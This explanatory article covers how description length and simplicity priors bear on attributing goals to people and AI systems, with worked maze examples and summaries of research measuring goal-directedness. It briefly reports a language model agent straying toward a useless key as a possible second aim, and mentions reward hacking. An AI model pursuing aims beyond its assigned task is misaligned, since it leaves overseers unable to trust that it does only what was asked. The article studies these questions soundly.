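# Simplicity and the attribution of goals: one goal or many separate preferences

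## Two ways to describe what a system does

Attributing a goal to a system, such as a person, an animal or a machine, means describing it as trying to bring something about. The same behaviour can always be described without a goal, by listing what the system does in each situation. How an observer should choose between the two descriptions is a question in epistemology, the study of what justifies belief. One long-standing answer is that the observer should give more credence to the shorter description. Statisticians and computer scientists have made that answer precise, and researchers who infer what people or machines want from their behaviour now rely on it and argue about it.

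A woman leaves her house at half past seven every weekday and reaches the station platform before the 7.52 leaves. She turns left at the church. When roadworks close the lane behind the church, she goes round by the school. In rain she waits for the bus, but walks if it is late. One neighbour explains that she wants to catch the 7.52 and knows the area. This is a single-goal account, which covers every situation with one goal and one way of pursuing it. Another neighbour writes in a notebook that she prefers left to right at the church, the school road when the lane is closed, the bus in rain, and so on. This is a separate-preferences account, in which nothing connects the entries. Both accounts correctly describe what she did on every past morning.

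Most of the formal vocabulary comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A policy is the full map from the situations a system can meet to what it does in each, like the notebook with no situation missing. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much, on the observer's account, the system wants it. A goal can be written as a reward function that gives, say, 1 for standing on the platform at 7.52 and 0 for everything else. The planner turns a reward function into a policy. It includes both the system's abilities and its failings, such as a good memory for streets or a habit of misreading timetables. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce a policy π form a planner–reward pair, written *p*(*R*) = π. An outside observer sees at most π and has to guess both *p* and *R*.

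### Measuring the length of an account

The description length of an account is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language. In a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the sequence itself. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and no procedure can find the shortest program for every object, so in practice people use narrower codes whose lengths they can calculate.

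A simplicity prior assigns each account a probability based on its length. Before looking at any evidence, the observer gives an account *L* bits long a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Few accounts fit perfectly. The woman oversleeps now and then, and a goal that explains 95 mornings out of 100 should not lose to a notebook merely because the notebook has the other five. The usual remedy is a two-part description length. For a hypothesis *H* and data *D* it is

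*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

the bits for the account plus the bits for the data once the account is in hand. The better the account fits, the smaller the second term, because, as Grünwald puts the idea, only the errors still need coding. Where the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*). His main illustration is a curve drawn through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large errors, while a polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and costs a great deal to state. The smallest sum usually belongs to something in between.

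The weak spot is the first term, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Grünwald calls this version of the method crude for that reason. The problem remains in recent work. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which applies two-part codes to neural networks, notes that there is a lot of freedom in specifying such a code, and that the choice in effect determines which hypotheses the method favours. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the two-part code as the most direct form of the principle and as generally longer than it needs to be. Its advantage for comparing two accounts of behaviour is that one can see what every bit describes.

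### A maze of 100 cells

Suppose a creature lives in a maze of 100 cells, and the observer already knows the layout. Each time the creature is in a given cell, it makes the same move, which is one of four possible moves. The separate-preferences account is a table that lists the move for each cell. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the whole table takes 200 bits.

The single-goal account specifies one cell as the goal, which takes log₂(100) = 6.64 bits. It also needs a planner that takes the shortest route to the goal and has a fixed rule for ties. If the planner takes 50 bits, the whole account takes 56.64 bits, as long as the creature never strays. Each exception must specify the cell where the creature strays (6.64 bits) and which of the three other moves it makes there (log₂(3) = 1.58 bits), which adds 8.23 bits after rounding.

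| Cells where the creature strays | Single-goal account (bits) | Table of moves (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6 | 200 |
| 10 | 138.9 | 200 |
| 17 | 196.5 | 200 |
| 18 | 204.8 | 200 |
| 75 | 673.8 | 200 |

The single-goal account is shorter than the plain table as long as it needs no more than 17 exceptions. The last row shows roughly what to expect if somebody had filled in the creature's moves at random. With four possible moves, the goal would then predict the wrong one about three times in four, and the single-goal account would be more than three times as long as the plain table.

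Under a simplicity prior, the single-goal account is favored by about 11 to 1 with 17 exceptions and disfavored by about 27 to 1 with 18. This sharp reversal shouldn't be taken at face value, because the 50 bits for the planner are an assumption and the code is crude. If the planner took 100 bits, the limit would drop to 11 exceptions. The code also leaves out the bits needed to mark where the list of exceptions ends, and wastes bits on the order of the list, which carries no information. A code that encodes the number of exceptions and then the set of cells they occupy would keep the single-goal account ahead up to 31 exceptions.

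Such details do not affect how the length of each description grows. The single-goal account includes its planner only once, while the table needs an entry for every cell. In a maze of 1,000 cells, the table takes 2,000 bits, while the goal takes 9.97 and the planner still takes 50. A goal therefore saves the most bits when a system meets many situations and acts toward the same end in nearly all of them.

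### Why fit decides nothing

An observer can't identify a system's goals just by asking which ones fit its behaviour, because every policy maximises some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct one by setting *R*(*s*, *a*) to 1 if *a* is the action the policy takes in situation *s*, and to 0 otherwise. A planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy exactly. For the creature in the maze, this function rewards each move in the table and no other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version that also covers systems that act partly at random, with a reward of 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for the rest. If the policy contains no randomness, it is the only optimal policy for that reward.

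So we can also describe the notebook as a goal. We could say that the woman wants to turn left at the church and to take the school road when the lane is closed, and that she gets everything she wants.

Rohin Shah used this point in a debate about advanced AI, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences exposes itself to certain loss. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. That person will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. To avoid all such losses, the arguments go, an agent must maximise the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a reward to each outcome or whole history. Shah replies that this does not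 imply that a competent AI system will pursue goals, because whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. A robot that lies on the floor twitching is perfectly coherent if its utility function ranks those twitches highest.

The argument is sound within its limits, and Shah's critics mostly try to add to it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) contends that agents with preferences face some pressure to make them consistent. She thinks an agent that starts out caring about money is more likely to end up with a more consistent concern for money than with a preference for one sequence of twitches. This is a claim about which goals are likely, and it can't be established just by showing that a goal fits the agent's behavior. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another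 critic accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and focuses instead on whether it is useful for an observer to model a given thing as a maximiser.

An observer needs some limit on which reward functions count, and the usual candidate is shortness. It rules out a reward function that rewards exactly the moves the system made, at least when the alternative is a short planner with a short goal, because that function contains the whole table of moves and is as long as the table. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) applies the same limit to reward machines, small networks of nodes that let the reward depend on what has happened so far. Several machines can make the same policy optimal, so the inference problem has no unique answer, and the paper therefore defines a minimal machine as one with the fewest nodes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, however, that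 shortness does not single out a goal when the planner is also unknown.

### Dennett's real patterns

The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs and desires such an agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a test based on compression to address whether the beliefs and desires are really there.

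Dennett considers a picture of 900 black or white dots, printed as alternating bars with random noise added. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, a sender can use fewer bits by stating the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and listing the dots that break it. The list grows with the noise until this method no longer saves any bits. He proposes that a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone can come up with it. The single-goal account of the creature in the maze is also a rule plus exceptions, and by this test its goal is a real pattern up to the seventeenth exception.

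Treating a system as having goals can greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict it. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by one fixed rule. In principle, patterns on the grid can form a working computer that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rule would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to find out what comes next, while one who treats the pattern as a chess player can think of a good move for White and expect that. This prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machinery, but Dennett accepts that risk as a normal part of using a short description.

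His test is permissive, though. A description passes if it is more compact than the raw data, so several different descriptions can pass at once. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors, Brown uses a complicated rule that gets more dots right, and both make money. Similarly, two readings of one person's beliefs and desires may both be compact and reliable over the years and still disagree about a momentous decision. Dennett holds that there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them correct. The philosopher James McAllister finds two criteria for real patterns in Dennett's paper, economy of description and projectability, which is a pattern's capacity to carry over to cases outside the data. An account can be economical but project badly, for instance if the bars stop at the edge of the picture.

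### Predicting, explaining and helping

How much this matters depends on why the observer is attributing a goal. For prediction, the account only has to be right about the cases that come up. The table of moves is right about every cell and fails only when someone moves a wall, because it has no entries for the new layout. The single-goal account still gives an answer then, since the planner can compute a new route, but its answer is only as reliable as the assumption that the creature would look for one. A predictor can also leave out the list of exceptions and keep just the goal and an error rate, as Jones does with his dots.

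Explanation requires more, because it concerns what produces the behaviour. Dennett prints a second set of barred pictures, made by almost the reverse of the first process. He began with blurred clusters of dots and sharpened them until edges appeared. The bars look much the same, and one short description fits both sets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett disagrees, and thinks it can be rational to keep the simple description even when there is good evidence about which process was used. His view makes sense for someone placing bets, but someone who wants to repair the printer needs to know which process produced the pictures.

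An observer may also want to satisfy the system's preferences, and perfect prediction is not enough for that. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that already knows a person's entire policy. Watching longer would teach this observer nothing more, but it still can't tell which reward function the person has. They measure mistakes by regret, the value lost by acting on the wrong reward function. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

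Both neighbours can predict where the woman walking to the station will be at 7.40. Offering her a lift there is kind if she wants to catch the train, but it takes away the best part of her morning if she likes the turn at the church and the walk past the school. The driver can't tell which is true from the record of her past mornings.

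## Scoring simulated systems as goal-directed or reactive

Enlarging the maze lengthens the table of moves but leaves the goal almost unchanged, which suggests a criterion for having a goal. A policy can be written as a string with one action for each observation the system can receive. Most such strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a typical lookup table is about equal to the number of observations, up to a factor for the number of possible actions. A goal-directed policy has a much shorter description, consisting of a short procedure that reads the layout of the environment and returns a reward function, and a learning algorithm that works out the policy from it. For a maze, the procedure might find the exit, give it a reward of 1 and put a small penalty on every other cell, and the same few lines would work in a maze of a million cells.

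A learning algorithm can also produce an arbitrary table from a reward function like Armstrong and Mindermann's, but then the reward procedure contains the table and grows with the environment. How strongly the system optimizes has little effect on the length of its description. For example, a program that picks at random from the best tenth of its options has almost the same description as one that always picks the best.

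A system that always takes action A is a hard case for the criterion, because its description is extremely short but few people would call it goal-directed. Defenders of the criterion can reply that the system does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if something gets in the way, or that its only goal concerns its own output, while goals normally concern the world. Defenders who give either reply accept that a short description is not enough, and add a condition about obstacles or about what a goal may refer to.

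A chess program like AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, raises a different problem, which is deciding what to count as the player's complexity. The part that checks for checkmate might take 100 bytes, the training code 50,000, and the finished neural network a billion. By the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, the player's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because running time doesn't count and a program may spend a year training the network before it makes its first move. That is correct, but it describes how to regenerate the player and leaves out the billion bytes it uses during a game. The figure of 100 bytes is right only if the planner isn't counted. In the maze, the planner took 50 bits and the goal 6.64, so anyone who builds a score has to decide whether to include the planner.

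### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses probability to choose between describing a system as a device and describing it as an agent. Describing it as a device means directly giving a rule from inputs to outputs, while describing it as an agent means giving a function it optimises. Every physical system fits both descriptions, so the paper compares how well each one predicts the system's behaviour.

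Newton's laws predict a falling stone's parabolic path, while a goal of reaching the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Although this network only reacts to the board, a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

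The calculation begins with a set of possible devices. Each device *d* assigns a probability to the system's next output, given everything that has happened so far. Multiplying these probabilities along the whole record gives *d*(*y* | *x*), the probability of all the outputs *y* given the inputs *x*. The observer gives each device a prior weight *w* and takes the weighted average:

*M*_device(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*).

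This average, called a mixture, does not depend on finding the single best device, since devices that predict badly contribute almost nothing to it.

The agents get a mixture of their own. For each candidate goal *u*, Orseau and colleagues compute the best actions and assume that the agent takes one of them except for some fraction ε of the time, when it does something else. They average over all values of ε, so the observer need not know in advance how competent the agent is. The result is π_u(*y* | *x*), and the mixture is

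*M*_agent(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*).

With a prior probability of one half for each kind of description, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *y*, *x*) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

In the general theory, the weights can come from a simplicity prior, which gives a device or goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Without a limit on running time, any agent can then be described as a device, and this description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of a fixed interpreter. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a prior that penalizes devices for computing time. Agents are still not penalized for the time they spend planning, so almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting goals by 2^(−2ℓ), which counts each bit of a goal twice. The factor of two is only an example; a different one would move the line between agents and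 devices.

### The gridworld results

The experiments used a much simpler version. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move, which makes 24 contexts and about 280 trillion possible tables of reactions. An agent has one of four equally weighted goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

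Orseau and colleagues report each mixture's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path. Lower scores are better. The scores are description lengths, and dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits. If one mixture scores 1 lower than another, the odds in its favor are multiplied by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent with one fixed goal |
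|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (shortest route: 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing target midway | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The device mixture learns its table as it goes. In a new context it gives each move a probability of one quarter, and after five visits that all led to the same move it gives that move two thirds. Circling therefore soon adds little to its penalty. Giving every move a probability of one quarter throughout would give a penalty of 34.66 over 25 steps, so the balloon goals did worse here than uniform guessing.

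The agent mixture incurs the penalty for its goal only once. Picking one balloon out of four adds 1.39, and allowing for unknown competence adds ln(*T* + 1) over *T* faultless steps. A perfect walk of 20 steps with a single best move at each step therefore has a total penalty of at most 4.43, compared with 27.73 for listing the moves. Each step with two equally good moves adds 0.69. On the straight path, the agent's lead of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1. The device also does fairly well on that path, since a reflex of continuing in the same direction predicts much of it.

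Poor performance does not rule out a goal. The walk to the blue balloon took nearly twice as many steps as necessary, yet the agent account still scored better by 11.49. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is strong evidence of a goal.

The random path shows a limit of the method. Guessing evenly would give a loss of 138.63 over 100 steps, which is lower than the loss of either mixture, so by Dennett's test neither account captures a pattern. Bayes' rule still gives the device a probability of 0.92, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the device has the smaller loss. A high probability of being a device can therefore mean either that the system follows a simple reflex or only that the balloon goals fit even worse than a set of reflexes that also fit badly.

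The experimenters also chose the four candidate goals. Somebody watching the wall-follower might say that it wants to avoid walls, or to stay near them, but neither goal was on the list, so its score of 45.55 shows only that it was not trying to reach a balloon. The experimenter could also steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so these were not blind trials on systems of known design. The paths show that the calculation gives sensible results in clear cases, but they provide little evidence about how often it would be right about a system whose workings were independently known.

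### The price of changing goals

The path on which the triangle changes target matters most for the choice between one goal and many preferences. The triangle heads toward one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent has a single fixed goal, half the trip looks like a series of mistakes, and the agent account scores 92.14. The device account does far better, with a lower score of 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then allow the agent to change goals occasionally, an idea they took from experiments on how people judge goals. This reduces the agent account's score to 30.30, well below the device account's.

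The change comes from a "switching prior." At step *t*, the agent draws a new goal with probability 1/(*t* + 1) and keeps its current one with probability *t*/(*t* + 1). The probability of keeping the same goal throughout is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/(*t* + 1) after *t* steps. If an agent never needed to switch, allowing switches therefore lowers the log-probability of its behavior by at most ln(*t* + 1), or 4.6 over 100 steps.

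A change of goal at step *t* adds ln(*t* + 1) to the score for the switch, plus the logarithm of the number of candidate goals to specify which comes next. With four goals, the total is about 4.8 at step 30 and 6.0 at step 100. Listing a single move outright adds 1.39. A new goal therefore has to account for about four moves at step 30, and five at step 100, before it gives a lower score than listing them. In the experiment, allowing changes lowered the agent's score by almost 62, many times the amount a switch adds.

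The switching prior covers the whole range between describing an agent by one lasting goal and describing it by a list of moves. A single goal gives a short description, and a few goals that each last a while give one nearly as short. If the agent changes its goal at every step, the description is longer than the list, because specifying each goal takes more information than specifying each move. How many changes count as reasonable depends on the prior. Under the 1/(*t* + 1) rule, an observer expects about four draws of a new goal in the first hundred steps and ever fewer after that. An observer who used a constant rate would assign a different description length to late changes.

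It is also not always clear what counts as a change of goal. Suppose the woman on her way to the 7.52 train turns round at the church, walks home, and sets out again with her ticket. If the only candidate goals are places, she changed her mind twice, but if "catch the train with a ticket" is also a candidate, she had one goal all along, which takes a few more bits to state. Using the four balloons as the candidate goals excludes goals of that kind.

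### Measuring fit alone

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness. In a world that moves in steps, with *n* actions available at each, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

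MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(*a*_t | *s*_t) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *s*_t is the situation at step *t*, *a*_t is the action the system takes, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The policy π_β models an agent that pursues *U* with competence β. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. MacDermott and colleagues derive π_β by taking, for each level of success, the most random policy that achieves that level, which avoids adding assumptions beyond the goal and the competence. The score uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour.

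In the running example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it scores the same, because β can be negative and the measure counts any consistent relation to the goal. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, since the best β halves. If the system's actions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero.

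In terms of the two-part description length, this measure is the saving in the second term, *L*(*D* | *H*), and it omits the first term, the length of the goal itself. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with a table of reflexes, while MacDermott and colleagues compare them with random guessing. Under this measure, a reflex that always ends at the cheese therefore scores as high as a plan that does.

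The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the system toward a cliff. Mixing in random moves made the policies worse. For the environment's own reward function, the score was 2.4 at a random-move setting of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, and close to zero from 0.6 upward. When a small neural network searched for the reward function that best fitted each policy, the scores were 26.1 at 0.1, 2.9 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. The network's scores are much higher at the low settings, and part of the gap may come from its freedom to shape a reward function to the behaviour with no penalty for its complexity.

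In a second test, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy for each size. The score for the true reward function was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. An easy goal is one that many policies achieve, so achieving it provides less evidence of trying. The neural network found reward functions that scored between 32.1 and 35.4 throughout. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for just those squares predicted it better than the reward for which it was optimal. The goal with the best score was therefore not the one the experimenters had used to produce the policy. (With one square the network found only 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, because its search can stop short of the best fit.)

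A measure that takes the best score over a class of goals can never go down when the class grows. If the goals may refer to the system's own actions and the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by allowing only certain variables in the goal, such as positions on the grid, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Leaving out actions also keeps the system that always does A from scoring high, at least when A has no consistent effect on any variable the observer has listed.

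### Charging for complicated goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, bring simplicity back in by counting how many places have a reward. They compare different ways of drawing a policy at random. An observer can pick every action blindly, or can put random rewards on all the transitions between states and take a policy that is optimal for them. The observer can also put rewards on only a few transitions, and Xu and Rivera treat such a sparse reward function as a simple one. The score of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods:

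*G*(π) = *P*(π | sparse rewards) / *P*(π | blind choice).

Summing over all reward functions is not feasible, so a classifier is trained on policies produced by both methods to predict which method produced each one. If it gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from the sparse-reward method, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The results are mixed. In random worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, the classifier could distinguish optimised policies from blind ones, and the best clue was whether a policy stayed put in a state. Policies that were optimal for some reward function tended to keep moving and to keep more states within reach. With the same clues, however, the classifier did not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, which is the comparison that isolates simplicity. A more elaborate classifier did separate them in a taxi-driving game, but tests on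 policies from other sources were inconclusive.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B, in some runs with feedback on every word fragment and in others with feedback on only one or ten. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of run using the model's internal activity, even on a second set of mathematics problems. This shows that sparse feedback has a detectable effect on the model's internal activity, but not that the model has a sparse goal, or any goal.

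Sparsity is also a rough proxy for description length. In the maze of 100 cells, specifying rewards on ten unrelated cells takes ten addresses of 6.64 bits each. A reward on "every cell in the left half" has a much shorter description, but it covers 50 cells, so counting rewards scores it as five times as complex.

A measure by Vanessa Kosoy, which Xu and Rivera describe, uses description length itself. For a given goal *u*, it looks for the shortest policy that achieves *u* at least as well as the observed system does, and takes its length *K*(π′). It then subtracts the length of the goal together with the machine on which the observer describes it:

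*g*(π) = max over *u* and *M* of [ min *K*(π′) − *K*(*u*, *M*) ].

A system scores high if a policy that matches its behaviour takes many bits to specify and its goal takes few. The system that always does A scores near zero because its policy is already as short as a policy can be, so specifying a goal instead saves almost no bits. A random table also scores near zero because any goal that fits it is about as long as the table. This scoring method avoids the "always do A" objection without restricting what goals may mention.

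The measure has more difficulty with the chess program because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A policy for winning at chess can be as short as the rules, the goal and a search through every possible game. The difference in complexity between the policy and the goal is therefore never larger than a short search program, however well the system plays. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either, because it includes Kolmogorov complexities and a maximum over all goals.

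### Goals set in advance

Later work has mostly given the system a goal and measured how well it pursues that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that scores such as MacDermott and colleagues' mix up trying and ability. A weak system may do its best and still look aimless. Their measure compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all the abilities it has shown elsewhere:

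GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of ability − random result).

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, and the model could build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one, its goal-directedness (GD) score is 0.5.

The tasks involved stacking three to five blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them, and could take as many noisy measurements of each block as it liked. In a separate task, Everitt and colleagues tested how accurately the same model could estimate a single height, then used its errors to simulate how good a tower it could have built. Most of the eight models they tested in March and April 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Because the experimenters set the goal, the measure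 does not need to penalise complicated goals. It also cannot show that a model with a low score was pursuing a different goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to detecting a second aim. They told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on grids of different sizes and compared its moves with the shortest routes. The model was less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Turning or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. That would be surprising if the model relied on memorised reactions to particular layouts.

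In another version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, and 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. A score for fit to the official goal shows only a small loss. Orseau and colleagues' model of an agent would also treat those moves as noise, because it spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong actions. If the mistakes go toward the key often enough, an account that includes a second, weaker attraction to it could be shorter than one that lists unexplained mistakes.

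Description length also appears in two other works from 2025, neither of which uses it as a penalty on goals. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares what happens with a regulator on and with it off. It proves that, up to a constant, the evidence in favour of "on" equals the drop in Kolmogorov complexity of the outcome:

log₂ [ *m*(on) / *m*(off) ] = *K*(off) − *K*(on) ± constant,

where *m* is a simplicity prior over all programs. A thermostat turns a wandering temperature record into a nearly flat one, and the flat record takes fewer bits. What has to be short here is the outcome, and a system with an elaborate but successful aim could make the outcome longer. Nor does a simpler outcome require anything that one would naturally call a goal, as a brick wall that shelters a wind gauge also flattens its readings.

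*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests Kolmogorov complexity for measuring the complexity of an agent's goals, on a scale from no goal to unbounded complexity. A goal with a longer description gets a higher grade, whereas a simplicity prior would count the extra length against attributing that goal to the agent. However, the scale does not track description length consistently. Agents at the minimal and low levels both have a single goal, but at the low level it takes a longer sequence of actions to reach, and the description "win at chess" stays the same length however long the game lasts.

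| Measure | What it scores | Does a more complicated goal cost more? |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues, general theory | Agent mixture against device mixture | Yes, if the weights are 2^(−length) |
| Orseau and colleagues, gridworld | The same, with four balloon goals | No, but each change of goal does |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Prediction compared with random guessing | No |
| Xu and Rivera | Likelihood under sparse rewards | Roughly, through the number of rewards |
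| Kosoy | Length of policy minus length of goal | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues | Share of ability used | No, the goal is given |
| Arghal and colleagues | Agreement with the shortest routes | No, the goal is given |
| *The Algorithmic Regulator* | Drop in complexity of the outcome | No |

### Which cheese the mouse wants

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. Some of their examples do little to support this. They point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which seems reasonable when nothing the mouse does could affect whether it gets cheese.

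Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It may want the cheese now or want to secure it for later. If the experiment never separates these goals, they all predict the same movements and get the same score on a measure of fit. The experimenter can swap the cheese for another food or delay the meal, but each new test leaves finer distinctions unresolved.

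Penalizing longer descriptions would help choose among the remaining goals. "Cheese" is shorter than "cheese before noon", so the penalty favors "cheese" for a mouse that nobody has tested in the afternoon. The penalty helps choose between "cheese" and "relief from hunger" only after somebody has decided which term is basic and which needs a definition.

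## Whether simplicity alone can identify a goal

Agreeing on a list of basic terms would not settle which planner the system uses. Most of the measures above assume that the system usually takes the best action and otherwise errs at random. People err in more regular ways. They forget, put things off and act on false beliefs, so an observer has to infer their failings as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for short descriptions can't identify both the goals and the failings. They first made the argument in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017) and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018.

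The observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. There are finitely many situations and actions, and she always does the same thing in the same situation. This last restriction keeps the proofs short, but the results also hold for people whose actions depend on what happened earlier.

### Any reward function fits any policy

According to the paper's Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function *R* there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The woman who walks to the station could therefore want above all to avoid trains but have a planner that takes her to the platform anyway. Her behaviour limits which planners can be paired with which reward functions, but alone it rules out no reward function.

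Researchers usually avoid this problem by considering only a few planners. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which simulated agents with different tastes walk around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Evans and colleagues considered six planners. An agent could be rational apart from random errors, or it could be diverted from its plans by a nearby doughnut shop, with or without foreseeing this. Each of these three types either knew which restaurants were open or was unsure.

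The inference went fairly well because there were so few planners and none worked against the agent's own tastes. Even so, one conclusion was that the agent either chose very erratically or failed to foresee its own temptations. An agent that hardly cares where it eats also behaves much like one that cares a lot but chooses erratically, so the observer can explain such behavior by a fact about the planner or by a fact about the reward function.

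Results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, often no longer apply once the observer gives more weight to simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is their argument that simplicity doesn't help here.

### Three degenerate pairs

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" constructs three "degenerate" planner–reward pairs, which produce the right policy but which nobody would accept as an account of what a person wants.

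| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The woman and the 7.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, (*p*_π, 0) | Returns π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows her routine |
| Greedy, (*p*_g, *R*_π) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action π takes, 0 for the rest | She wants each turn for its own sake |
| Double negative, (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action π takes, 0 for the rest | She hates each turn and always does what she hates most |

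The greedy pair is the separate-preferences account written as a planner and a reward function, with the notebook treated as the goal.

To show that these pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

1. attach the zero reward function to a planner;
2. attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
3. apply a planner to its reward function, which gives a policy;
4. reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function;
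5. turn a policy into the planner that always returns it;
6. turn a policy into the reward function that rewards its actions.

Applying operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, to any pair that produces π gives the indifferent pair. Operations 3, 6 and 2 give the greedy pair, and adding operation 4 gives the double negative. Each operation is a small piece of code, such as a function call, a minus sign or a loop over the available actions.

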